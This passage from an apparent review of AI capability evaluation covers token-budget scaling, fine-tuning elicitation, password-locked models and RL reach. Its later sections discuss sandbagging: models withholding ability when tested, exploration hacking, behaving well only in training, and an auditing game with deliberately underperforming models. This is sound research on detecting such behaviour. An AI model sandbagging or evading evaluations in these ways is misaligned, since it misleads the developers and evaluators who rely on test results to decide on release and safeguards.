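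The HealthBench gain is doubtful because the grading was noisy. McFadyen and colleagues checked the grader, GPT-4o-mini, against two stronger models and found that it scored 17% of answers too high by more than 0.20, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1, and about as many too low. They argue that the errors cancel out, which would be true of an average, but pass@k keeps the best of several scores and so favours answers scored too high. If the errors were independent, at least one of ten answers would be scored too high by that much 84% of the time. The real figure is lower because the errors clustered on particular questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, the same grader wrongly accepted only one of 2,186 incorrect answers, so that gain is much more secure.

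*Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026) looks at one task at a time to explain why ten short runs can't simply replace a long one. With independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds rises slowly. If each attempt has a small chance of success, raising the overall chance from 10% to 90% takes about 22 times as many attempts. The number of tokens an agent needs to complete a given task in one long run varies much less. Below that amount the agent almost never succeeds, and above it the agent usually does. If a task needs about 5 million tokens, ten runs of 1 million will probably all fail.

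This also suggests why benchmark scores often rise in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the computing budget. If the amounts of computing that different tasks need are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, each doubling of the budget lets the model solve about the same number of additional tasks.

Cost can change the choice. *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning* (2026) compares methods by

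−ln(1 − p) / c,

where p is the probability of success and c is the cost of an attempt. The value stays the same however many independent attempts someone buys. An attempt that costs $1 and succeeds 10% of the time scores 0.105, so an agent run costing $10 would have to succeed 65% of the time to match it. In the experiments reported there, the agent did worse than independent attempts by the same model at equal cost.

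*Interaction Scaling* (2026) found the reverse on 15 hard coding tasks with Claude Sonnet 4. With 1,000 tokens, picking the best of several attempts solved 80% of the tasks, while a loop in which the model revised its work using feedback solved 58%. With 5,000 tokens, the loop solved 93% and picking the best attempt solved 78%. The findings probably differ because of how much the agent learns between steps. A long run is worthwhile when feedback is informative, but without such feedback, starting over at least avoids building on an early mistake.

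### What newer models do with a larger budget

McFadyen and colleagues separate three ways a newer model can improve on an older one. Reach is the share of tasks that a model solves in at least two runs, which excludes single flukes. Reliability is how often it succeeds on the tasks within its reach. Efficiency is how few output tokens it needs for them. If an older model solves a task once in ten runs and a newer one solves it four times, the newer model has gained reach. If both always solve the task but the newer model uses half the tokens, the newer model has gained only efficiency.

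The share of tasks within reach grew between the oldest model and the newest on all six benchmarks analysed this way. The estimated increase was about 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the capture-the-flag tasks and only 3.5 on SWE-Bench Pro. Reliability improved on every benchmark except HealthBench.

Efficiency improved less evenly. The newest models needed about a quarter as many output tokens as the oldest on the capture-the-flag tasks they could solve, but showed no clear reduction on FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam. The capture-the-flag result could have been distorted by comparing the models on different tasks, since newer models also solve harder ones. On the 27 tasks that every model could solve, the newest needed about 40% as many tokens as the oldest.

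AISI reports in its blog post that, despite these averages, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

Newer models gained mainly by solving harder tasks, which tend to need more tokens, so testing with a small fixed token budget misses more of their ability than of an older model's. An evaluator who kept the same budget for years to make results comparable could therefore underestimate progress.

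### Cybersecurity: from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens

AISI first reported this problem in its cybersecurity tests. *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which AISI published with the security company Irregular in March 2026, explains that larger token budgets had rarely changed results before, because models lost track of the task or failed to recover from errors. The models released around November 2025 could use budgets 10 to 50 times larger than usual. They solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

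Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of points, which makes thorough testing expensive. A run at the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, but evaluators have to run many tasks several times.

The budget also affects AISI's estimates of how fast models are improving. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, reports an 80% time horizon that had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI measured it with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI knew this limit was low but kept it so that results from different years would be comparable, and because without it the best models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

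Two months later, AISI published estimates for larger budgets. The 80% horizon of the best models was about 14 hours at 50 million tokens, compared with about 2 hours at 2.5 million. For one recent model, the horizon rose from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours. Among models released in the previous year, the trend in horizon length was about 60% steeper at the larger budget. For example, a 60% steeper trend would shorten a doubling time of 4.7 months to 2.9 months.

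The direction of this result is much better established than the 14-hour figure. In May the longest task in AISI's set took an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer ones, a 14-hour horizon is longer than any task it tested and depends on the shape of the fitted curve. Mythos Preview had also solved all six of the longest tasks on every attempt with only 2.5 million tokens. If a larger budget raised that model's horizon, it must have helped with shorter tasks that the model had been failing. This would be possible because an expert's time is only a rough guide to how hard a task is for a model.

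More direct evidence comes from The Last Ones, a task that AISI estimates would take an expert about 20 hours. No model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

### Do longer tasks need proportionally more tokens?

A fixed budget would distort time horizons in a predictable way if longer tasks always needed more tokens. To check, AISI took 78 of its capture-the-flag tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the time a skilled human needs for each with the fewest tokens any agent had used to solve it. The relationship was roughly a power law with an exponent between 0.7 and 1.0. If tokens depend on human time, this means

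tokens = a × (human time)^b,

with b between 0.7 and 1.0 and a constant. A task that takes a person 60 times as long would then need between 18 and 60 times as many tokens.

AISI's round figures don't fit this. The same footnote puts a one-minute task at thousands of tokens, an hour-long task at millions and a week's work at billions. Going from a minute to an hour would then multiply the tokens by about 1,000, which requires an exponent of about 1.7. Going from an hour to a 40-hour week would multiply them by about 1,000 again, which requires an exponent of about 1.9.

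AISI doesn't say whether it fitted tokens to human time or human time to tokens. If the exponent describes how human time grows with tokens, then tokens grow with human time to a power between 1.0 and 1.4. That is closer to the round figures, but a task 60 times as long would still need at most about 350 times the tokens. The round figures may also describe typical runs, while the fit uses the successful run that took the fewest tokens. The fit may also understate how fast tokens grow with human time, because it can include only tasks that some agent solved within its budget and so leaves out the long tasks that need the most tokens.

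The Last Ones agrees better with the fitted exponent. If an hour-long task takes 1 million to 2 million tokens, then 30 million for a 20-hour task implies an exponent between 0.9 and 1.1. But AISI also cites a test in which a model used up to 1 billion tokens on software that would have taken an engineer weeks to rebuild. Until AISI publishes the full analysis, the figures are enough to show that a fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first, but not to calculate the budget for a month-long task.

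People also disagree about what a rising token count means. Some fear that recent progress came largely from spending more on each task, which can't continue once an AI costs as much as a human. *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* (2026), from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that larger tasks take more work for humans too. If a model completes a task twice as long for twice the cost, its cost relative to a human has not changed. Redwood would count only a rise in that relative cost as inference scaling. It expects a model's cost to grow in line with task length up to some point and much faster beyond it, with better models moving that point towards longer tasks. This is a hypothesis, since the charts use invented data.

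AISI's estimates suggest that a token budget 20 times larger gave a time horizon about 7 times longer, so the tokens allowed per hour of human work rose from about 1.25 million to 3.6 million. These figures are limits, not the amounts models used, so the change in tokens used per hour of human work could be quite different.

### Reporting a curve

According to METR's review, a score at one fixed cost is enough if the curve of score against spending levels off early. If the curve keeps rising, evaluators can report how much each further increase in spending adds, or the cost of reaching a chosen score. They can also find the largest budget at which the agent still does at least as well as a human given the same money. After one of its models disproved the unit distance conjecture, a famous problem, OpenAI measured its models' success on that one problem at different amounts of computing.

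METR also warns that a curve taken from one long run may differ from one built from separate runs at each budget. An agent told it has a day will plan differently from one told it has a week. AISI's curves come from long runs, so the score at 1 million tokens comes from an agent that still had millions more to use. An agent told to finish within 1 million tokens might have scored higher.

Readers often can't tell what budget was used to get a published score. McFadyen and colleagues examined 61 published sources of results on these benchmarks, and 42 gave no token limit. Nearly half omitted the number of answers the model could submit.

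AISI is working on ways to measure full curves with less computing. These include "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a model stops solving new tasks, and a tool called optstop, which puts more runs where the results are uncertain. Jorgensen and colleagues found that 20 runs, each stopped at 1 million tokens, were enough to tell successive generations of models apart. The full evaluation took 535 runs of up to 50 million tokens each.

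The evaluators' low-compute runs could not reliably predict which new tasks the next model would solve. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both Astra models completed AISI's hardest simulated network attack in every finished run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never completed it. A curve of GPT-5.6 Sol's complete solutions would have been flat at zero, so extrapolating it would not have predicted the Astra models' success.

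## What does further training bring out that prompting misses?

A model that fails every attempt at a task may succeed after a little training on similar tasks. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, which prompts, scaffolds and larger token budgets do not, so it can bring out an ability even when the tester knows no prompt that would. But it can also teach the model a new ability, so a higher score may not show what the model could do before the training.

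Testers use two main kinds of training. Supervised fine-tuning uses demonstrations, which are tasks paired with good answers, and adjusts the weights to make each token of those answers more likely. Reinforcement learning uses graded attempts, so the tester has to recognise a good answer but doesn't have to supply one. In a common version called GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to the same question and a checker gives each a reward R of 1 or 0. The algorithm then computes each answer's advantage:

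A = (R − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all eight are wrong, none is better than the average, so the model learns nothing from the question.

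### Password-locked models

With an ordinary model, nobody can tell whether fine-tuning has brought out everything, because nobody knows how much there was to find. Greenblatt and colleagues solved this problem in 2024 by hiding abilities that they had already measured. They built password-locked models, which do a task well if the prompt contains a password and badly if it doesn't. The procedure has four steps:

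1. Train a capable model to do the task as well as possible. Its way of answering is the strong policy.
2. Train a much smaller model to imitate those answers. It attempts the task but does it badly, and its way of answering is the weak policy.
3. Fine-tune the capable model on both kinds of answer. Prompts with the password come with strong answers, and all other prompts come with weak ones.
4. Try to recover the strong performance through further training, without using the password.

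The usual password, placed before and after the question, was "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!" Most of the prompts paired with weak answers contained a wrong password, which taught the model to respond only to the right one.

The gap between a locked model's scores with and without the password is the most that training can be expected to recover. If the model scores 60% with the password and 10% without it, and training raises the score without the password to 50%, then training has recovered 40 of the 50 hidden points.

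Greenblatt and colleagues used four main tasks: writing code, solving competition mathematics problems, explaining the mistake in a faulty program, and answering MMLU's multiple-choice questions. For the first three, the capable model was a DeepSeek model with 7 billion weights and the weak one was Pythia-1B, which has 1 billion. For MMLU, they used Mistral-7B and a larger Pythia model. They used separate problems for locking the models, unlocking them and measuring the result.

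### What demonstrations recovered

On the tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. MMLU, a multiple-choice test, needed a few hundred. A choice among four options conveys at most two bits of information, and Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution is more informative and harder to memorise.

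Training on demonstrations from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others, and in a model with both code and mathematics locked, training on one helped with the other. This still happened when each area had its own password, although on MMLU the effect varied by subject. An evaluator who has no demonstrations of a task may therefore be able to bring out the ability with demonstrations of related tasks.

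Poor demonstrations limited the result, no matter how many were used. After training on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model, the locked models outperformed Llama but scored lower than they did with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens a safety test in which Anthropic fine-tuned Claude 3 on demonstrations from an earlier Claude model.

Even the reference answers were inadequate training data for the task of explaining faulty code. Reinforcement learning had made the strong policy better than those answers, so training on them left a large performance gap, while training on the strong policy's own answers almost closed it. The same problem would arise with a model that is better than people at a task, because people can't demonstrate a skill they lack, and a model that learns to imitate them may perform only at their level.

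As a check, Greenblatt and colleagues also trained the locked models on weak answers. This slightly raised scores on two of the four tasks, so some of the recovery may come from disturbing the lock rather than from what the demonstrations contain. Good demonstrations had a much larger effect.

### Why reinforcement learning needs some early successes

Greenblatt and colleagues also tried to unlock the models by training them only on their own graded attempts. In expert iteration, one of their methods, the model wrote 640 answers, the tester trained it on the best 64, and the cycle repeated 50 times. This recovered most of the hidden performance on writing and criticising code.

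Reinforcement learning worked less well on mathematics. Pythia-1B is very bad at mathematics, so a locked model that imitated it produced few correct solutions to reinforce, and one that had learned to output random tokens produced none. Training first on a few mediocre demonstrations often led to good results in fewer steps.

If a model succeeds one time in ten, a group of eight answers has a 57% chance of containing at least one success. That chance falls to 0.8% if the model succeeds one time in a thousand, and to about one in 125,000 if it succeeds one time in a million. Expert iteration has the same weakness, because if every answer is wrong, the best 64 chosen for training are wrong too. Both kinds of training can therefore miss an ability if no person can demonstrate it and the model almost never shows it by chance.

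### Is a locked ability like a naturally hidden one?

Greenblatt and colleagues trained each model to do its task well shortly before hiding that ability, which may have made the ability unusually easy to recover. The lock also follows a simple rule, whereas a real model's performance may depend on context in much more complicated ways.

One experiment tested part of this concern with tiny models that learned to apply sequences of simple functions to four digits. Some models learned the functions before the lock was added, while others trained with the lock from the start. Those trained with the lock from the start needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock to the same extent, though still only a small number.

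Hofstätter and colleagues later tested elicitation methods on models with hidden abilities, including models locked in a new way. Fine-tuning worked best. Worked examples in the prompt did reasonably well, as did prefilling, in which the tester writes the start of the model's answer. Directly altering the model's internal signals was not effective.

*Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) found that fine-tuning did not always beat prompting. On one password-locked Mistral model, five worked examples in the prompt produced 58% accuracy, while two kinds of fine-tuning averaged 39% and 28%, with large differences between runs. Fine-tuning did better on a Mistral model locked by circuit breaking, which disrupts the model's internal signals. It reached 55% and 58% there, compared with 27% for the worked examples. An evaluator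 with access to the weights should therefore still try good prompts.

### Do trained models solve anything new?

An experimenter knows that a password-locked model had the ability before it was unlocked, but someone testing an ordinary model sees only that its score rose after training. Since 2025, researchers have disputed whether reinforcement learning with automatic grading, the method behind many reasoning models, reveals existing abilities or teaches new ones.

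Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning. They used pass@k, the chance that a model solves a problem at least once in k attempts. If the training had added abilities, the trained models should have solved problems that the original models could not solve in any reasonable number of attempts.

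The models given further training did better than the originals with one attempt per problem, but the originals caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion weights scored about 9 points higher than its trained version when each had 128 attempts. In one training run, the success rate with one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the rate with 256 attempts fell.

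To see how both can happen, suppose the original model solves problem A 20% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B.

| | One attempt, average | 256 attempts, average |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11% | 99.7% |
| After training | 45% | 50% |

The training made the model four times as reliable on a single attempt and removed one of the two problems from its reach.

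Yue and colleagues also looked at which problems the models solved. On a set of competition problems, those that the trained model could solve were nearly all ones that the original could solve too. They then measured how likely the original model was to write the trained model's solutions, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) Σ log P(tokenₜ)),

where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability the original model gives each one. A low perplexity means that the text is typical of the model. The trained model's solutions had perplexities in the lower part of the range for the original's own solutions, although this check covered only two problems.

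Distillation is supervised fine-tuning on the output of a stronger model. A model distilled from the long written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 beat the original at every number of attempts. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can add new ways of reasoning, while the reinforcement learning they tested makes existing ones more likely. The models they tested had at most 32 billion weights, and they left open whether much more training would change the result.

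### Were the original models just guessing?

A model given hundreds of attempts at a mathematics problem may reach the right answer through bad reasoning. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that this explains why the original models appeared to catch up with the trained ones. They counted an attempt as successful only if a second language model judged its reasoning to be correct as well. On this measure, a trained model with 32 billion weights stayed ahead of the original at every number of attempts up to 1,024.

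They also explain how training can improve reasoning when the grader checks only the answer. Let c be the share of attempts with sound reasoning, α the chance that sound reasoning gives the right answer, β the chance that flawed reasoning does, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In large groups, the average advantages are

(1 − c)(α − β)/σ for sound reasoning, and
−c(α − β)/σ for flawed reasoning.

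Training that rewards right answers makes sound reasoning more common as long as it leads to the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does. For example, suppose a model reasons soundly in 20% of its attempts, and gets the right answer 90% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. If each attempt is scored by how many standard deviations its reward is from the mean, sound attempts average about +1.5 and unsound ones about −0.4. But if the model never reasons soundly, training has no sound reasoning to reinforce, so this argument explains how sound reasoning spreads but not how it first appears.

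Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection about guessing. They read the reasoning by hand for the hardest problems that the original models had solved, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 school mathematics problems and five of six competition problems. They found the same pattern in programming, where a guess is very unlikely to pass all the tests. Wen and colleagues cite another team that found a lasting advantage for its trained model on newer programming problems.

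The hand checks are more trustworthy than an automatic judge, but there were very few of them. Wen and colleagues checked their judge by hand, but a judge that rejects untidy reasoning would underrate original models, which often write less clearly. Lucky answers probably explain some of the catching up in mathematics, but they don't explain the programming results well.

### Combining skills the model already has

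Reinforcement learning might also teach a model to combine skills it had used only separately. In a 2025 experiment, Yuan and colleagues taught models the functions f and g individually, and the models then learned to compute f(g(x)) through reinforcement learning. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) found that a model with the component skills, once trained this way, kept its lead over the untrained version even when each had 512 attempts.

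Other studies found that further training brought out much less. *OMEGA* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning strengthened separate mathematical skills but rarely taught models to combine them, and that accuracy stayed near zero on problems that needed a new strategy. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning brought no improvement on combined problems unless the earlier training had included some.

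*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes an explanation for this disagreement: the result depends on whether the model ever produces a complete correct solution during training. Qu tested the idea with two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G turns 48213 into 82134 and then 12134.

Qu first gave three small models different amounts of supervised training, then applied the same reinforcement learning to all of them. The table shows how often each model solved new problems combining F and G in one attempt, before and after reinforcement learning.

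| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined problems | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined problems | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined problems | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

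After separate training on F and G, all three models performed each operation almost perfectly, but in 64 attempts they solved none of the test problems that combined the two. Only Gemma improved with reinforcement learning. Qu found that before this stage, Gemma had solved six of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough for it to start improving.

Reinforcement learning also raised the chance of success within 64 attempts, from 18% to 48% for Qwen3 with F, G and 100 combined problems. The training therefore did more than make the model reliable on problems it could already solve within 64 attempts. The original models might still have caught up with many more attempts.

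Testing the parts separately could also mislead evaluators. Models that had seen G only inside combined problems almost always failed when asked to perform G alone, yet used it correctly in some complete solutions. An evaluator who tested G only on its own would have concluded that the models lacked it.

Qu used small models and artificial tasks, and acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the component skills improves predictions. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey of the wider literature, similarly concludes that reinforcement learning mostly sharpens a model's choices where it already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the edge of its competence.

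Guidance from a teacher can extend the limit of what a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) describes a method that finds problems near or beyond that limit, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then applies reinforcement learning. This raised the success rate at 256 attempts as well as at one. Because the guidance came from outside the model, the result is better evidence that training taught the model new abilities than that it revealed existing ones.

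### How small a change is enough?

If a tiny change to a model greatly improves its score, the model probably already had most of what it needed. In *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning*, Akgül, Kannan and colleagues (2026) compared three models with four versions of them trained by reinforcement learning. At 96% to 99% of token positions, the original and the trained version ranked the same token highest. Where they differed, the trained version's top token was almost always among the original's top five.

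Akgül and colleagues then let the original model write solutions, but substituted the trained model's token wherever the two disagreed. This necessarily reproduced the trained model's accuracy exactly, because both models always chose their most likely token and the substitutions therefore recreated the trained model's output. The result is informative because so few substitutions were needed.

Even so, a solution can be very unlikely when each token in it is plausible. In a 1,000-token solution, 2% of positions is 20 tokens. If the original model had a 20% chance of choosing each of those tokens, it would choose all 20 about once in 10^14 attempts. It might reach the answer another way, but the plausibility of each token doesn't show that it could find the solution.

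Other experiments limited how many weights the training could change. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to bring a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on a set of school mathematics problems by training only 13 numbers (26 bytes). Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to match reinforcement learning. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights could close up to half the gap in performance. So few numbers can hardly store much new mathematical knowledge, but they could change which existing methods the model uses.

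Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs from its training examples. Just before the model trains on each example, they record its surprise at the correct answer, Lᵢ = −log₂ P(answer), in bits. They then subtract the average surprise of the finished model on new examples, L_test, for each of the n training examples:

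excess description length = Σ Lᵢ − n · L_test.

Suppose a model trains on 100 examples and ends with a surprise of 2 bits on each new one. If its surprise was 50 bits on the first example and 2 on each of the rest, it absorbed 48 bits. If its surprise fell steadily from 50 to 2 over the whole set, it absorbed about 2,400. The first pattern suggests that the model needed only one example to identify which existing ability to use, while the second suggests that it was learning the task gradually.

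One example can be enough because it shows the model which kind of reply the tester wants. Without one, a model asked "What is 2 + 2?" might reply "4", "a simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". *Bits That Count*, which applies the measure to language models, reports that a few bits in one example can often recover a large part of a model's best performance when training elicits an ability, and that the pattern differs when training teaches a new one.

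The measure depends on the training method, and the output format can distort it. For example, a model may quickly learn to begin with "The answer is" and only later learn to answer correctly. Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for gaining an ability.

### Interpreting a higher score after training

When a score rises after training, an evaluator can run the original model many times on the same test problems. If that model sometimes solves them with sound reasoning, the training made an existing ability more reliable, and someone with an automatic checker could have found a solution by retrying.

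If the original model never succeeds, the amount and content of the training matter more in judging whether it revealed an ability or taught one. Training on a single demonstration almost certainly revealed an existing ability if it improves performance on many different problems, while training on thousands of solutions from a stronger model could easily have taught a new one. Between these cases, the training may have taught the model to combine skills it already had, and whether to call that "revealing" or "teaching" is largely a matter of definition.

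When people can download a model's weights, an evaluator concerned with misuse should count the higher score after training, whether the training revealed an existing ability or taught a new one, provided a plausible attacker could afford it. The distinction matters more when people can use the model only through a company's interface. A user who can't fine-tune the model might still bring out an existing ability with the right prompt, but is less likely to get one that training had to teach.

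A score that doesn't rise is also hard to interpret. After reinforcement learning, the evaluator should check how many training attempts succeeded. If none did, the algorithm had nothing to reinforce, so the result is little evidence about whether the model has the ability.

### Developers' worst-case tests

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes two common approaches to safety testing. One is to prompt a version of the model that doesn't refuse requests, which lets a developer use the same model for many tests. The other is to fine-tune the model for each dangerous task.

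OpenAI used both before releasing the weights of gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) reports how the larger version performed after OpenAI's staff trained it to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

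Scores rose substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because the model became more capable and partly because it no longer refused to answer. On one set of questions, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the trained version beat the human expert baseline. The trained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's o3, a stronger model whose weights are not public, beat the trained version on all but one of the company's own biology tests, but the two scored about the same on tests run with the non-profit SecureBio.

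Training made little difference in cybersecurity. The score on professional-level hacking challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error. In simulated networks, every model failed every task unless it received hints. Other techniques, including choosing among several possible actions at each step, added at most four points. Most failures came from general weaknesses such as poor time management or giving up too early. OpenAI had already trained gpt-oss extensively as an agent, so Wallace and colleagues were not surprised that more specialised training added little.

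They concluded that releasing the model would add little to the risk from existing open models, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison was cautious in one respect, because they gave the rival open models no such training and so probably underestimated what those models could do.

The test may still have missed the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data was limited and their scaffolds were simple. They relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is better at strengthening what a model can already do than at supplying missing facts. They note that someone might achieve larger gains by using further pre-training to restore hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original pre-training data.

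## What happens when a model withholds its ability?

The methods described so far work best on a model that does as well as its set-up allows. A model might instead sandbag, doing worse than it could because someone is testing it. The low score looks just like one caused by a poor prompt, but a better prompt may not raise it.

### Two causes of the same low score

A model that needs a better prompt fails no matter who is asking or what depends on the answer. Evaluators can learn from other models and tasks how large the gap between score and ability usually is in such cases, because nothing in the model makes the gap larger on the tests that matter most. A sandbagging model would do better on the same question if it didn't look like part of a test, or if a high score had different consequences. It may also underperform only on dangerous tasks, and then its results on ordinary benchmarks are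 a poor guide to the gap on those tasks.

A tester can look for sandbagging, in which a model withholds its ability, by keeping the questions the same and changing only what the prompt says about the consequences of the score. If the score changes, unclear instructions can't be the whole explanation. Sandbagging differs from refusal, which a tester can see in the output and try to remove.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) lists several ways a model could come to sandbag. It might do so to protect its own aims, or a developer might train it to fail particular tests. It could also happen by accident. Training that penalises only open refusals might teach a model to give poor answers instead, and a failed attempt to remove dangerous knowledge might only hide it. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a report by the think tank IAPS, this matters because Anthropic,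 OpenAI and Google DeepMind all rely partly on evaluations when they decide on release and safeguards.

### The auditing game

Taylor and colleagues, from AISI, Anthropic and the research organisation FAR.AI, tested whether evaluators could catch sandbagging in a game between two teams of three or four people. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on some tests unless the prompt contained a password. The other team had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on which tests, without knowing how the models were trained. The tests included reasoning puzzles, programming, difficult science questions, hacking challenges and noughts and crosses.

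To win, the investigators had to give each sandbagging model at least a 90% probability of sandbagging and each honest model at most 50%. They first had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and examine the models' internal activity. They then had another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models on up to 16 correct solutions from a stronger model.

| Model | What it did | Probability of sandbagging, without training | With training |
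|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Underperformed on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Underperformed on hacking challenges only | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest | 95% | 95% |

The investigators classified one model correctly without training and two with training, which is worse than tossing a coin. They first concluded that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". Taylor and colleagues suspect the investigators exaggerated their probabilities to meet the thresholds for winning.

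Prompting misled the evaluators most. They expected the right prompt to improve a sandbagging model more than an honest one, but Cedar, which was sandbagging, improved less than Yew, which was honest. Even prompts unrelated to the task sometimes raised an honest model's score. The evaluators also overestimated Yew. It was in effect the same small Llama model they already had as a trusted reference, but they expected it to be more capable, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

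### What one demonstration recovered

Training was much better at restoring performance. For each task, the investigators took a single transcript of a stronger model solving a problem, trained the sandbagging model on it repeatedly and kept the version that scored highest. On every task where they tried this with Cedar, it scored higher than it had with its password. They ran out of time to train Oak on a hacking challenge, but Taylor and colleagues did so after the game, and its score rose by about 35 points. One correct demonstration of a task was therefore enough to restore both models' full performance on it.

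The size of the gain was a poor measure of how much a model had withheld. The password raised Oak's score on the hacking challenges by only 13 points, so most of the 35-point gain must have come from something other than removing the sandbagging. The investigators also kept the version that scored highest on the same test, which probably exaggerated the gains.

Honest models sometimes improved as well, so the method did not establish which models were sandbagging. Baobab, an honest model, gained 10 points on the science questions, and the investigators continued to suspect it. The trusted reference model gained 10 points on some of the reasoning puzzles. Most models reached almost 100% at noughts and crosses because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could win by repeating the moves in the demonstration.

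If a model scores higher after training, its earlier score understated what it could reach, but the gain doesn't show why. That may be enough for an evaluator who wants only a good estimate of ability. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers train models on the evaluation task to remove possible sandbagging. They still want better ways to detect it, because a model that underperformed to protect its own aims would be a concern whatever its score.

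Training on other tasks raised Cedar's hacking score but not Oak's. A single science demonstration raised Cedar's score by 17 points on the hacking challenges and 41 points at noughts and crosses. Oak underperformed only on the hacking challenges, so training it on reasoning or programming gave it no examples of the behaviour that needed to change. The investigators took the lack of improvement as a sign that Oak was honest. Improvement across tasks wouldn't have proved sandbagging either, because a programming demonstration raised the trusted model's score on reasoning puzzles by 10 points.

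Greenblatt and colleagues found that training on one subject can unlock a model's ability in others. Evaluators most need this transfer when they can't produce a correct demonstration of a dangerous task, but Oak's result suggests it may fail if the model underperforms on that task alone. Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, but a model could defeat it by deliberately failing every attempt, which Taylor and colleagues call exploration hacking. They also warn that a model might perform well whenever it recognises that it is in training, then go back to underperforming elsewhere.

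Only two sandbagging models took part in the main game, both based on the same Llama model, so the results give no reliable success rate for any method. Sandbagging that arises without anyone training for it could also be easier or harder to deal with than these results suggest. Cedar and Oak had learned directly when to underperform, whereas another model might have to reason about it in writing, where a monitor could catch it. But a model that underperformed for reasons of its own might resist the training that worked on Cedar.

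### Changing a model's internal activity

An evaluator who has the weights can also alter a model's calculations while it answers. Hofstätter and colleagues found this ineffective, but two papers from 2026 report much larger gains.

Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, worked with activations, the lists of numbers that each layer of a model passes to the next. They recorded a layer's activations when a model answered honestly and when it underperformed. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v, which they scale to length 1. They then replace each activation h with

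h′ = h − (h · v)v + t v.

h · v measures how far h extends along v, and t is the corresponding value in honest answers. The edit therefore sets h · v to t and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged. Le and colleagues use an automated search to choose the five layers where they apply it.

Results from one small Qwen model show why the exact value matters. The quantity was about −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked. As Le and colleagues raised it, accuracy stayed low at first, then rose steeply at around 31, 61% of the way to the unlocked value. Setting the quantity to zero covers only 29% of the distance and recovered little of the missing performance. Simply adding to the activations, as Hofstätter and colleagues did, can fall short in the same way.

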